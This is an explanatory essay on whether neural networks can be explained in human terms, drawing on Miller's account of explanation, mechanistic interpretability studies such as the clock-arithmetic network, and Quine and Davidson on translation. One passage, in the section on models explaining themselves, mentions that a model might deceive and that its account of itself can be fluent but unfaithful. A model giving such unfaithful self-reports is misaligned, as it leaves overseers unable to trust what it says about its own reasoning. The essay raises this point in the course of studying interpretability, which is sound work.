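# Can a neural network be explained in the way people explain things to each other?

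## What explaining involves and what a neural network is

An explanation answers why something happened or why it is the way it is. Suppose a tenant asks a plumber why the upstairs radiator is cold at the top when the one downstairs is hot all over. The plumber answers that air has collected inside, so the hot water cannot fill it. The plumber is the explainer, the tenant is the recipient, and the cold radiator is the target, or what needs explaining. The answer can be short because both people have felt hot and cold metal and know roughly how air and water behave in a closed container, so the tenant lacked only one fact. The tenant now understands the cold radiator in the sense that they can do something new, such as guess what is wrong with the one in the bathroom or predict that the cold patch will come back if more air gets in.

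A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, may not share the tenant's senses or way of dividing the world into categories. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can explain a neural network the way the plumber explained the radiator. They disagree partly about what explaining requires and partly about what a network is.

### How people explain things to one another

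*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and reports four findings about everyday explanation.

People ask contrastive questions, meaning they want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the other thing. The tenant was asking why one radiator was cold when the downstairs one was not. If both had been cold, the right answer would have been different, probably something about the boiler.

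People also explain selectively. They pick one or two causes out of a great many, and various biases influence which ones they pick. The full cause of any physical event goes back to the Big Bang, as Miller points out, yet most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball stops.

Miller's third finding is that causes satisfy people better than statistics do. "Nine in ten cold radiators on this street have air in them" might be true and might be good evidence for the plumber's diagnosis, but it does not explain why the tenant's radiator is cold. A statistical generalisation works as an explanation only when it comes with a cause for the generalisation itself.

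Finally, explanation is social. Miller describes it as a transfer of knowledge through conversation or some other interaction, in which the explainer fits the explanation to what they think the recipient already believes. The plumber would have given an apprentice a different answer, about where the air was coming from. Miller quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who had described explaining an event as trying to convey information about its causal history to someone else. Philosophers dispute whether knowledge really passes from one person to another this way, but the description identifies the roles of explainer and recipient well enough.

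To show what these findings would mean for a machine, Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their legs, eyes and wings. A user asks why it called one picture a spider instead of a beetle. It answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, and it highlights the legs it counted. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs. It replies that nearly all the eight-legged animals in its training examples were spiders. The user objects to this statistical answer because an octopus can have eight legs too. The conversation goes smoothly only because Miller has stipulated that the program sorts by legs, which the user can also see and count. A real image recogniser may not use features that people can identify in this way.

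In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compared Miller's account with the methods then in use in machine learning. They argued that most of those methods produced something closer to a scientific model than to an explanation. The methods usually fitted a simple model to the complicated one, for instance by giving each input a single weight for how much it counted, and then offered the simple model as the explanation. They compared this to Newtonian physics, which works for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Experts can use an approximation safely if they know where it fails, but a lay person may not even know that it is an approximation.

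An example they adapt from Miller shows how such a model goes wrong. A creature with six legs and four wings is probably a bee. If people hear that it has three wings, they will assume it is a bee that has lost one, but if they hear that it has two, they may decide it is a fly. A single number for how much the wings matter can't capture this difference.

Mittelstadt and colleagues wanted explanations of machine decisions to be contrastive, selective and interactive, with the content fitted to the recipient's beliefs and capacities. One method that goes some way towards this is the counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what change in their data would have led to a different decision. To find one, a computer searches for altered data *c* that solve

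min over *c*, max over *λ*:  *λ*(*f*(*c*) − *T*)² + *d*(*c*, *x*)

Here *x* is the person's actual data, *c* is the altered data, *f* is the model and *T* is the output the person would have preferred. The search favours small changes because *d*(*c*, *x*) measures how far the altered data are from the real data. Increasing *λ* raises the penalty when the model's output for *c* differs from *T*. The computer tests the altered data on the model itself, so it doesn't need a simplified version of it. But the method returns only one alternative, which may not interest the recipient.

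The method also depends on inputs that people already understand. A law-school applicant knows what an exam mark means, but pixel values mean little to anyone. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reproduces a well-known picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon once someone adds noise too faint to see. It is true that the network would have classified the picture as a panda if those pixels had been slightly different, but knowing this doesn't help anyone understand the error.

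### Concepts, inputs and experience

The panda case lacks a concept that both the network and the recipient could use. Philosophers have never agreed on what concepts are, so Freiesleben describes what they do. A concept sorts cases: someone who has the concept of a metro can fairly reliably recognize both Munich's and London's systems as metros. A concept also helps someone perform a task. A child has the concept of addition if she can correctly solve sums she has never seen before. She may have it only in part, for example if she can add positive numbers but makes mistakes with negative ones.

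Neither role involves language or consciousness, so a machine could in principle have concepts in this sense. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so the set of human concepts changes over time. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had rich ideas about hunting that no one understands today. A machine concept is a distinction that a network makes and uses, whether or not people make it too. The definition allows a person to learn a machine concept, which then becomes a human concept as well.

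We can similarly distinguish sensory input from perceptual experience. Sensory input is the signal a system receives, such as a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour for an image recogniser, or a string of numbers that record sound for a speech system. Perceptual experience is what it is like to see the colour or hear the sound. A digital camera receives sensory input, but hardly anyone thinks it sees the way a person does. So we can't tell whether a network experiences anything just from the fact that it takes in pixels.

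### What a neural network is

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a unit with inputs 0.2 and 0.9 and weights 3 and −1 gets a sum of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so it outputs 0. If the first weight were 5, the sum would be 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the unit would output 0.1. This output, called the unit's activation, depends on the input, while the weights stay fixed once training is over.

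The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how, in a network that processes images, the first layers may pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces.

Training sets the weights, starting from values that do nothing useful. The network processes an example, a program measures how wrong the output was, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the error. The cycle repeats, over billions or trillions of examples for the largest models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn, "but not what they learn". Engineers choose the data, the layout of the units and the measure of error, but they do not choose the weights by hand or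 write down what the network should look for.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that researchers fully understand those lines. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can read every weight and compute every activation, so with enough paper they could work out by hand what the network would answer to any picture. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they knew felt that they grasped how it told a cat from a dog. The tenant could use the plumber's answer to predict what would happen in a new case, but researchers with a complete description of the network still had to run the whole calculation.

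Lillicrap and Kording argued that understanding something requires a short description of it, and that some things may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, though people have long tried to explain the game in instructional books. Object recognition looked similar, since engineers had trouble shrinking networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, much below 100,000 adjustable numbers. People could not understand even these smaller networks. Lillicrap and Kording attributed this to the complexity of the world. An adult's knowledge of balloons includes rubber, foil, clowns and a song in which they are red, and no formula generates that list.

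They left open the possibility that someone would find a better language for describing trained networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have been looking for one since, trying to explain a network's behaviour by finding the causal steps inside it. One early obstacle was that a single neuron rarely stands for just one thing. Freiesleben discusses a unit in an image network that seems to respond to cat heads, car fronts and the bodies of bees. Researchers therefore increasingly look for representations spread over many units. A representation here is a pattern of activations that tracks some property and that the network uses. Freiesleben's test for a representation has two parts, which match the two roles of a concept. The pattern has to appear when the concept applies, and removing or altering it has to change what the network can do with the concept.

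The 2019 complaint is weaker now but still partly applies. Barez and colleagues catalogue mechanisms that researchers have traced in language models, but warn that such accounts are often incomplete and hard to extend to long, complicated behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still "largely a qualitative science", which relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles.

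However, Lillicrap and Kording's argument applies only to a working description of the whole network. When people explain things to each other, they pick out one or two causes of one event and never give a description of that kind. Even if a network is too complicated to summarise, there might still be a good answer to why it called one picture a cat and another a dog. But the person receiving the explanation has to be able to make sense of the causes it picks out.

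### Where a network falls

Two parties to an explanation can share both senses and concepts, as the plumber and the tenant more or less do, or they can share senses but differ in concepts. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 mechanics problems, typed on cards, to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked them to sort the cards by how they would solve the problems, without using pencil and paper. Both groups made about the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, and both made nearly the same piles when they sorted the cards again. But the undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike. All eight put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral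 students grouped problems that looked nothing alike but could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy. The two groups shared five of the 20 categories in the analysis.

So the undergraduates had different concepts from the doctoral students, and they applied them consistently. "Solve it like the last one" would have misled them if the last problem involved a spring and this one did not. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer report in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to replicate the study often fail because the result depends heavily on which problems the researchers choose, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Teaching can close the gap, since doctoral students in physics were once undergraduates.

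A sighted person and a person born blind share most of their concepts but not the sense of sight. Experiments at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021). This counts against an old intuition, going back to John Locke, that a blind person could memorise that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding of colour. Many people born blind also know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to the *Consensus Paper*, a joint review by researchers on abstract concepts. Some differences remain. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows,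 but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows, a gap in particular facts that a sentence could fill.

In the remaining case, the two parties share neither senses nor concepts. No two people are in that position, so the evidence on how humans explain things to each other doesn't cover it, even though that is where such evidence would be most useful.

Which of these four cases a network fits depends on the network and on what counts as a sense. A model that takes in images and sound shares sight and hearing with people if a sense is a channel of input, and the nearest comparison is then the expert and the novice. If a sense requires perceptual experience, the same model may share none. Networks also differ in their concepts. A language model has trained on an enormous amount of human writing and uses human words competently, so it somewhat resembles the blind person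 who has learned about colour from talk, except that the blind person can still touch, hear and taste. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human commentary to learn from. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not use. Barez and colleagues also allow for both, but say that researchers have barely studied the latter. One network could therefore fit several of the four cases, depending on which of its concepts an explanation needs.

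### Three tasks that the question runs together

"Explaining a neural network" can mean that a researcher explains the network to other people. The network is then the thing being explained, like the radiator. It does not need to share anything with the explainer or the recipient, because both are human. The researcher has to find the causes of the network's behaviour and describe them in concepts that people have or could acquire. Miller separates finding an explanation from passing it on, and in this task finding it is most of the difficulty.

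Explaining a network can also mean that the network explains its own behaviour, as a chatbot does when a user asks why it gave a certain answer. Miller's fourth finding applies in full here, since a good answer has to fit what the user already believes. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose building on this by having a language model keep track of what the user knows and where the user is confused, as a teacher does with a student, and help the user understand the model over many turns of conversation. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine the network's internals, and they concede that conversation may leave things out and suits high-stakes safety work less well, where a model might deceive. A plumber who gives the wrong cause will usually find out when the radiator stays cold, but a network's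 account of itself can be fluent and well fitted to the listener without being faithful, meaning that it does not match the steps the network took.

The third task is to learn about a network's subject rather than the network itself. A chess program, for example, may contain knowledge about chess that people want to learn. Kim and colleagues imagine a language model with AlphaZero's skill that questions a player to find out what they already understand, then teaches a new chess concept step by step, using puzzles just beyond that level. They treat this as a use of the same conversational method, but the test of success is quite different. The lesson succeeds if the player wins more games and can say why the new moves work, even if nobody can say which activations produced it.

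## The view that a network is explained like any other mechanism

A plumber can explain a radiator without sharing any senses with it, and scientists explain kidneys and volcanoes, though these have no concepts or experiences. A researcher who explains a network to other people may be doing the same kind of work. If so, explaining a network takes effort and good methods, but not a new idea of what an explanation is.

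### Explaining something that nobody understands

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) defend this view in *What is Interpretability?* by applying four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to a network.

- On the deductive-nomological account, we explain an event by deducing it from a law together with the facts of the case.
- On the inductive-statistical account, we explain it by showing that a statistical law and the facts made it probable.
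- On the causal-mechanical account, we explain it by citing the causal processes and interactions that led to it.
- On the new mechanist account, we explain it by identifying the parts and activities that regularly produce it, without gaps.

Their example is a network that reads mammograms and sorts breast tissue into four classes by density, since dense tissue raises the risk of cancer. It has 18 layers and was trained on 41,479 images, and in a hospital trial its classifications matched expert assessments 90% of the time. Suppose it classifies one mammogram as dense. A deductive explanation would calculate that answer from the pixel values, every weight, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. A statistical explanation would instead cite the training procedure and the images to explain why the network is usually right. The two causal accounts would describe how numbers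 pass from unit to unit until the network outputs a class.

The deductive explanation runs to millions of numbers, too many for anyone to take in. Erasmus and colleagues say it is still an explanation, because adding complexity to an explanation never stops it from being one. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract iron and someone has brought a magnet close. If we added the friction of the table, the starting distance and the laws of motion, the deduction would be longer and harder to understand, but it would still be a deduction. Understanding depends on the person as well as on the explanation. The engineer who built the mammogram reader may understand an explanation that means nothing to the radiologist who uses it.

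This accounts for the trouble Lillicrap and Kording described, because they had an explanation of their network but didn't understand it. But a tenant who received a list of the position and speed of every water molecule in the radiator would say that the plumber hadn't explained anything, and Miller's survey suggests that most people would agree. Some philosophers also hold that nothing counts as an explanation unless it gives its audience understanding. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people often learn a correct explanation before they understand it, so explanation and understanding must be different. That seems right, but people who ask for an explanation still aren't asking for a list of numbers.

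On this view, people are asking for an interpretation, which means turning an explanation into a second one that is easier to understand. One way is to explain less. Suppose a network has learned to drop the minus sign from any number, so that it computes *h*(*x*) = |*x*|. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can use *f*(*x*) = *x*, which is simpler and exactly right for those inputs. Another way is to replace the explanation with an approximation, which carries the risk Mittelstadt and colleagues described, that a lay person won't know where it fails. A third is to translate. An explanation that mentions some variable *v* becomes much clearer once a researcher works out that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on the scan. Translation works only if people have a word for *v* or can find one.

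### Studying a network as a biologist would

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, propose that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers should investigate it as they would an organism. Biologists break a behaviour down into smaller functions (decomposition), work out which part of the body performs each one (localisation), and sometimes rebuild the system from its parts to see whether it still works (recomposition). Kästner and Crook think methods built to answer one narrow question, such as counterfactual explanation, can't replace these strategies, because such methods don't show how the system will behave in a new situation.

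They illustrate this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important part of the image would highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP went by the label rather than the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found units that respond to both images and text. With that knowledge, they could explain the mistake and predict similar ones.

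Their main case is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues noticed that some of its units respond to curves. They traced the connections back through five layers and about 50,000 weights, and found that early units detect edges at particular angles, later units combine these into lines and rough curves, and others combine those into proper curves. To check whether the units were recognising curves in general or only a few particular curved objects, the team tested them with artificial curves, and the units responded whatever the colour or fill. One researcher then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, using only the explanation as a guide, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, because a researcher who misunderstood the circuit would probably not have produced a working copy.

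### The explanation inside the model

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further with their Explanatory View, which holds that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour that researchers can extract. They argue that a network that does well on unseen cases must have picked up regularities from its training data, and that those regularities leave structure inside it in the form of computations over learned representations. They call an ideal account of a model's behaviour in terms of this structure the model's ur-explanation, from the German prefix for something original.

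It may be safer to say that a network contains causal steps, which a correct explanation would describe, than to say that it contains an explanation. The tenant's radiator contained a pocket of air, but it didn't contain an explanation of why it was cold. The idea is useful either way, because it means an explanation can be right or wrong about what happens inside the network, as well as about its outputs.

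Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Suppose two pupils both answer that 7 × 8 is 56. One remembers the answer, and the other doubles 7 three times to get 14, 28 and 56. The explanation that a pupil doubled 7 three times is behaviourally faithful for both pupils but explanatorily faithful only for the second.

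They also set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability:

- **Model-level.** It concerns the network itself and not the larger product around it, which may include search tools or several models working together.
- **Ontic.** It refers only to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The rod grew because metals expand when heated" cites a law and fails, whereas "its atoms vibrated harder and moved further apart" passes.
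- **Falsifiable.** Some possible evidence would show that it is wrong.

These conditions are much stricter than those of Erasmus and colleagues, who accept a deduction from a law as a full explanation. They also cover only the network, while people mostly deal with whole AI products. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that a correct account of the network may not be enough to explain what the product does.

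To judge whether an explanation matches a network's own steps, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument that philosophers have used to defend belief in electrons. They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and changing those activations has the expected effects, it would be something of a miracle for the explanation to be badly wrong. They think one explanation of a network that learned to add meets this standard.

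### A network that adds on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 is 4, because seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers on a 113-hour clock, which mathematicians call addition modulo 113. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but with only one layer. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes between 7 and 9.

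The network soon memorised the sums in its training set but got most others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it fairly suddenly began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned.

Its method is easier to follow on an ordinary clock. The hour hand moves 30° each hour, so 9 corresponds to an angle of 270° and 7 to an angle of 210°. The network handles each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines two angles by using a rule from school trigonometry:

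cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

For 270° and 210°, the cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5. A matching rule for the sine gives 0.87. The angle with this cosine and sine is 120°, where the hour hand points at four o'clock.

The network then has to turn this position into an answer. It does so by giving every possible answer *c* a score, cos(30°(16 − *c*)), where 16 is 9 + 7. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and this happens only at *c* = 4. But the neighbouring answers, 3 and 5, score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. So the method adds a second, faster hand, which moves 150° each hour:

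score(*c*) = cos(30°(16 − *c*)) + cos(150°(16 − *c*))

| Answer *c* | 30° hand | 150° hand | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The two hands' scores add up for the right answer and cancel out for its neighbours. The best wrong answers are now 2 and 6, which trail by a full point, whereas 3 and 5 had trailed by only 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five hands, which moved 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn for each step from one number to the next.

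Several kinds of evidence support this account. The activations rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase. Of the 512 units in the network's main hidden layer, 433 mostly follow a wave of a single speed. A formula with just five cosines, one for each hand, accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores the network gives to every answer for every sum. When the researchers removed the contribution of any one of the five speeds from the scores, the network did much worse. Removing everything except the five speeds reduced its error by 70%, apparently because what they had removed was only noise.

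The account also let the researchers watch the method develop during training, which they couldn't have done from the network's answers. They did this by measuring how well the network would do with the five speeds alone. It began to build the method after about 1,400 passes and had largely finished by 9,400, while still failing on new sums. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training cleared away what the network had memorised. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) puts the account to practical use by describing networks whose restricted designs leave less room for memorising. These networks are expected to learn the clock method more or less directly. The tenant could make similar use of the plumber's answer, and being able to use an explanation in this way is a fair sign of understanding it.

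This network has no human senses and doesn't add the way people do, yet anyone who can read a clock can follow what it does. Even sceptics tend to accept the account. In a public debate (Segerie and Bushnaq, 2023, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*), the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq dismissed almost all the reverse engineering done up to then and made an exception only for this case.

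The right answers alone would not have identified the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that networks can learn an algorithm other than "clock" for the same sums and named it "pizza". Some networks run more than one algorithm in parallel.

### Two accounts of the same networks

The clock account soon became part of a more general one, which led to a dispute. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine the elements of various groups, which are mathematical systems that include clock arithmetic as a simple case. Their main example was rearranging five cards in a row, which can be done in 120 ways. Given two rearrangements, the network was trained to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. The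 order matters, unlike in addition.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers. Mathematicians know how to choose these matrices so that multiplying two of them gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The network does this multiplication and then scores every candidate answer. The highest score goes to the candidate that, if undone after the two rearrangements, would return every card to its starting place. On a clock the matrices are rotations and the score is a cosine, so the method of Nanda and colleagues is a special case. Two families of matrices, called "sign" and "standard", accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and removing the rest did not hurt its performance. The researchers also found the matrices in the network's activations.

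*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the same set-up for five and six cards, but concluded that the network works mostly by elimination and doesn't need to multiply matrices. Almost every unit produced only a few distinct values, which sorted the rearrangements into classes. Some units' values depended on whether a rearrangement takes an odd or an even number of swaps, and others on where a particular card ends up. In one example, the two numbers that feed into a unit cancel to zero exactly when the combined rearrangement puts card 5 in first place, so if the unit is active, some other card must be there. With five cards and five places there are 25 such facts, and together they identify the answer.

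Both teams had experimental evidence, and both had studied a tiny network doing a task that mathematicians understand completely. Stander and colleagues wrote that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

This is a problem for the argument that a wrong explanation could succeed only by a miracle. Chughtai and colleagues had matched the scores, found the predicted patterns in the activations and run the right sort of experiments, and another team still disputed their account of the steps. But the two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests. The "sign" matrices record whether a rearrangement is odd or even, and the "standard" matrices record which card goes where. A network that worked by elimination would therefore leave much the same traces in its scores as one that multiplied matrices. The teams largely agree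 on what information the network uses but disagree about what it does with that information. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, both accounts may be behaviourally faithful, but at most one is fully faithful to the steps.

A defender of the ordinary view can say that biologists often have disputes like this and settle them with more experiments. This dispute went roughly the same way. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, described further structure in these networks and tested their explanation by using it to construct compact proofs about the network's performance. Researchers are less likely to fool themselves with this test than by only checking that an explanation fits a graph.

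Chughtai and colleagues also found that networks from different training runs all seemed to use the same general method, but which matrices a network learned, how many, and in what order varied almost arbitrarily. A researcher who has understood one of these networks knows what to look for in another but still has to examine it to find out which matrices it learned, whereas someone who has understood one radiator can usually fix the next.

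### Larger networks and a small worm

All these networks are toy models. Nanda and colleagues pointed out that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder problems. In the 2023 debate, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made this point using a study of GPT-2, an early language model. Researchers had tried to find out how it decides whether a sentence should continue with "John" or "Mary". He said their account of this one small choice was already huge and still didn't explain all of the model's performance.

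Bushnaq blamed the way researchers divided up the model. He compared it to recording every transistor in a laptop and asking whether each one belongs to the web browser. The transistors are the wrong units, and the programs would make sense to someone who found the right ones. He was confident that networks have such units because they work on cases outside their training data. He argued that if a network with more weights than training examples still gets new cases right, what it has learned must have a description shorter than the list of its weights.

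This may well be true, but it doesn't guarantee a description that a person could use. GPT-3, the model Bushnaq had in mind, has 175 billion weights, so a description a thousand times shorter would still have 175 million parts.

Kästner and Crook answer the worry about scale differently. Researchers don't need to go through the weights one by one, because the same patterns recur many times. InceptionV1, for example, has whole families of units that detect the same shape at different angles. Researchers can automate some of the work, and they can often stop well before they have explained everything, as the plumber did with the heating system. Researchers have since traced how a full-sized language model adds two numbers, although the model's output describes a quite different method. But Barez and colleagues' warning about the gaps in researchers' accounts still applies.

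Biology also offers a less encouraging precedent. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Decades later, nobody can work out the worm's behaviour from the map. If scientists can't explain a worm with 302 neurons from its wiring, explaining a network with billions of weights may seem hopeless.

Kästner and Crook consider a more general form of this objection, that scientists do not really understand living systems either. They reply that networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers know a network's design, its training data and the strength of every connection, whereas the worm map showed which neurons connect but left out much of what the connections do. Researchers can also run any experiment on a network with perfect precision, and build networks that are easier to study.

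These are real advantages, but they can't be enough, since Lillicrap and Kording had nearly all of them and were still baffled. A network's weights are a better wiring map than the worm's, but a wiring map alone doesn't explain what the parts do. People understood the clock and the curve detectors only after someone guessed what the parts might be doing and tested the guess.

### Purposes and prior theory

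Where such ideas come from matters, as a recent case shows. After the success with addition, researchers studied networks that multiply modulo a prime number, using the same tool, the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. They found nearly all the possible waves instead of a handful, so the network seemed to have learned something much harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the tool, because the usual Fourier transform suits addition and multiplication needs a different version. With the right version, the network that multiplies modulo 113 shows just a few clean waves.

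The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. In multiplication modulo 7, for example, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The number 2 is 3² (because 9 leaves a remainder of 2), and 6 is 3³ (because 27 leaves a remainder of 6). To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and looks up 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5. The exponents go round like the hours on a clock, with 6 hours for modulo 7 and 112 for the network's modulo 113.

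So the same network looked unintelligible or simple depending on the mathematics researchers used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this as a general feature of explanation, which they call theory-ladenness. Every method assumes something about what there is to find. The best explanation also depends on which concepts its recipients already have and what they want to do with it. Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs much more precision than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour in one direction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without supposing that one of these is the true level, and they see no reason to expect a single correct way to divide up a network either.

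That conflicts less than it seems to with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's belief that each model has a unique ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has a trivial explanation, the full record of its computation on a given input. This record matches every activation perfectly, so no explanation could be more faithful, but it is nearly useless. Researchers can therefore use faithfulness to rule out false explanations, but not to choose among the true ones. To choose, they need to know who the explanation is for and what that audience wants from it, which is close to what Miller found about everyday explanation. Williams and colleagues could accept all this and still insist that a proposed mechanism has to get the causes right.

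This doesn't make explanation a matter of taste. The tenant's and the apprentice's purposes affected what the plumber told them, but neither could have made it true that the boiler was broken. Similarly, *The Discrete-Log Clock* found a description in which the network's waves were clean, rather than making them clean by choosing a convenient tool.

A harder problem for the view is that every success so far has relied on something people already knew. Curves, clock arithmetic and the mathematics of shuffling are much older than neural networks. Bushnaq acknowledged in the 2023 debate that researchers had identified only what they already knew to look for, but he expected better methods to find unfamiliar algorithms too. Kästner and Crook are also fairly optimistic, because scientists have often invented new concepts when the old ones didn't fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more guarded. They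 call the idea that people can understand everything important in a network's behaviour Explanatory Optimism, and present it as a conjecture.

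## The view that people and networks can share a language

Some philosophers and researchers think that explaining a neural network is like explaining something to a person who speaks a different language. A tenant who didn't speak the plumber's language couldn't have understood his answer, but the plumber might still have explained the problem by pointing and drawing, because both could see the radiator and knew what a bubble was. On this view, a network's distinctions differ from people's, and someone has to match the two well enough for people to understand an explanation.

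Those who think people and networks can share a language disagree about why. Some argue that the two already share enough concepts, or eventually will. Others think they share too few, and that people will have to invent words for the distinctions networks make.

### Translating without a dictionary

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine described an extreme case of translation, which he called radical translation. A linguist arrives among speakers of an unknown language, with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", says "Gavagai?" when the next few rabbits appear, and notes whether people agree.

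Quine thought the linguist's guess that "gavagai" means "rabbit" was sensible but went beyond the evidence. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, so people would agree to "gavagai" at exactly the same moments if it meant "undetached rabbit part". The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but only after translating "same", and that translation could be adjusted to fit either guess. The linguist settles on "rabbit" because English speakers talk about whole animals.

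Researchers who label a unit in a network "curve detector" do something similar. They can run far more tests than the linguist, but they still choose the label from words they already have.

### Davidson's argument

Quine's linguist assumes that the strangers' language can be translated. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, asked whether translation could be impossible because the strangers' concepts were too different from ours. Many writers had thought so, including the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who claimed that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics that nobody can match to English. Davidson pointed out that Whorf made his case by explaining in English what Hopi sentences meant.

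Davidson first ties concepts to language. If we can translate what people say, we share their system of concepts, or conceptual scheme. A completely alien scheme would therefore need a language that we could not translate at all. We would then need some other reason to call it a language, and Davidson found two possible reasons in the work of people who believed in such schemes.

One idea was that a language organises the world, or our experience of it. Davidson replied that we can only organise something that has parts. Someone can organise a wardrobe by arranging the shoes and shirts, but would not know how to organise the wardrobe itself without touching them. If the alien language sorts things like shoes and shirts, it picks out things that we pick out too, and we have started to translate it.

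The other candidate was that a language fits experience, meaning that its sentences agree with all the evidence there could ever be. Davidson thought this was just a roundabout way of saying that the sentences are true. An alien scheme would then be a set of sentences that are mostly true but that we can't translate. He denied that we understand truth well enough, apart from translation, to make sense of this. He relied on a test from the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to give us, for every sentence *s*, a statement of this form:

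*s* is true if and only if *p*

Here *p* is the sentence *s* translated into our own language. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation, we have nothing to put in place of *p*.

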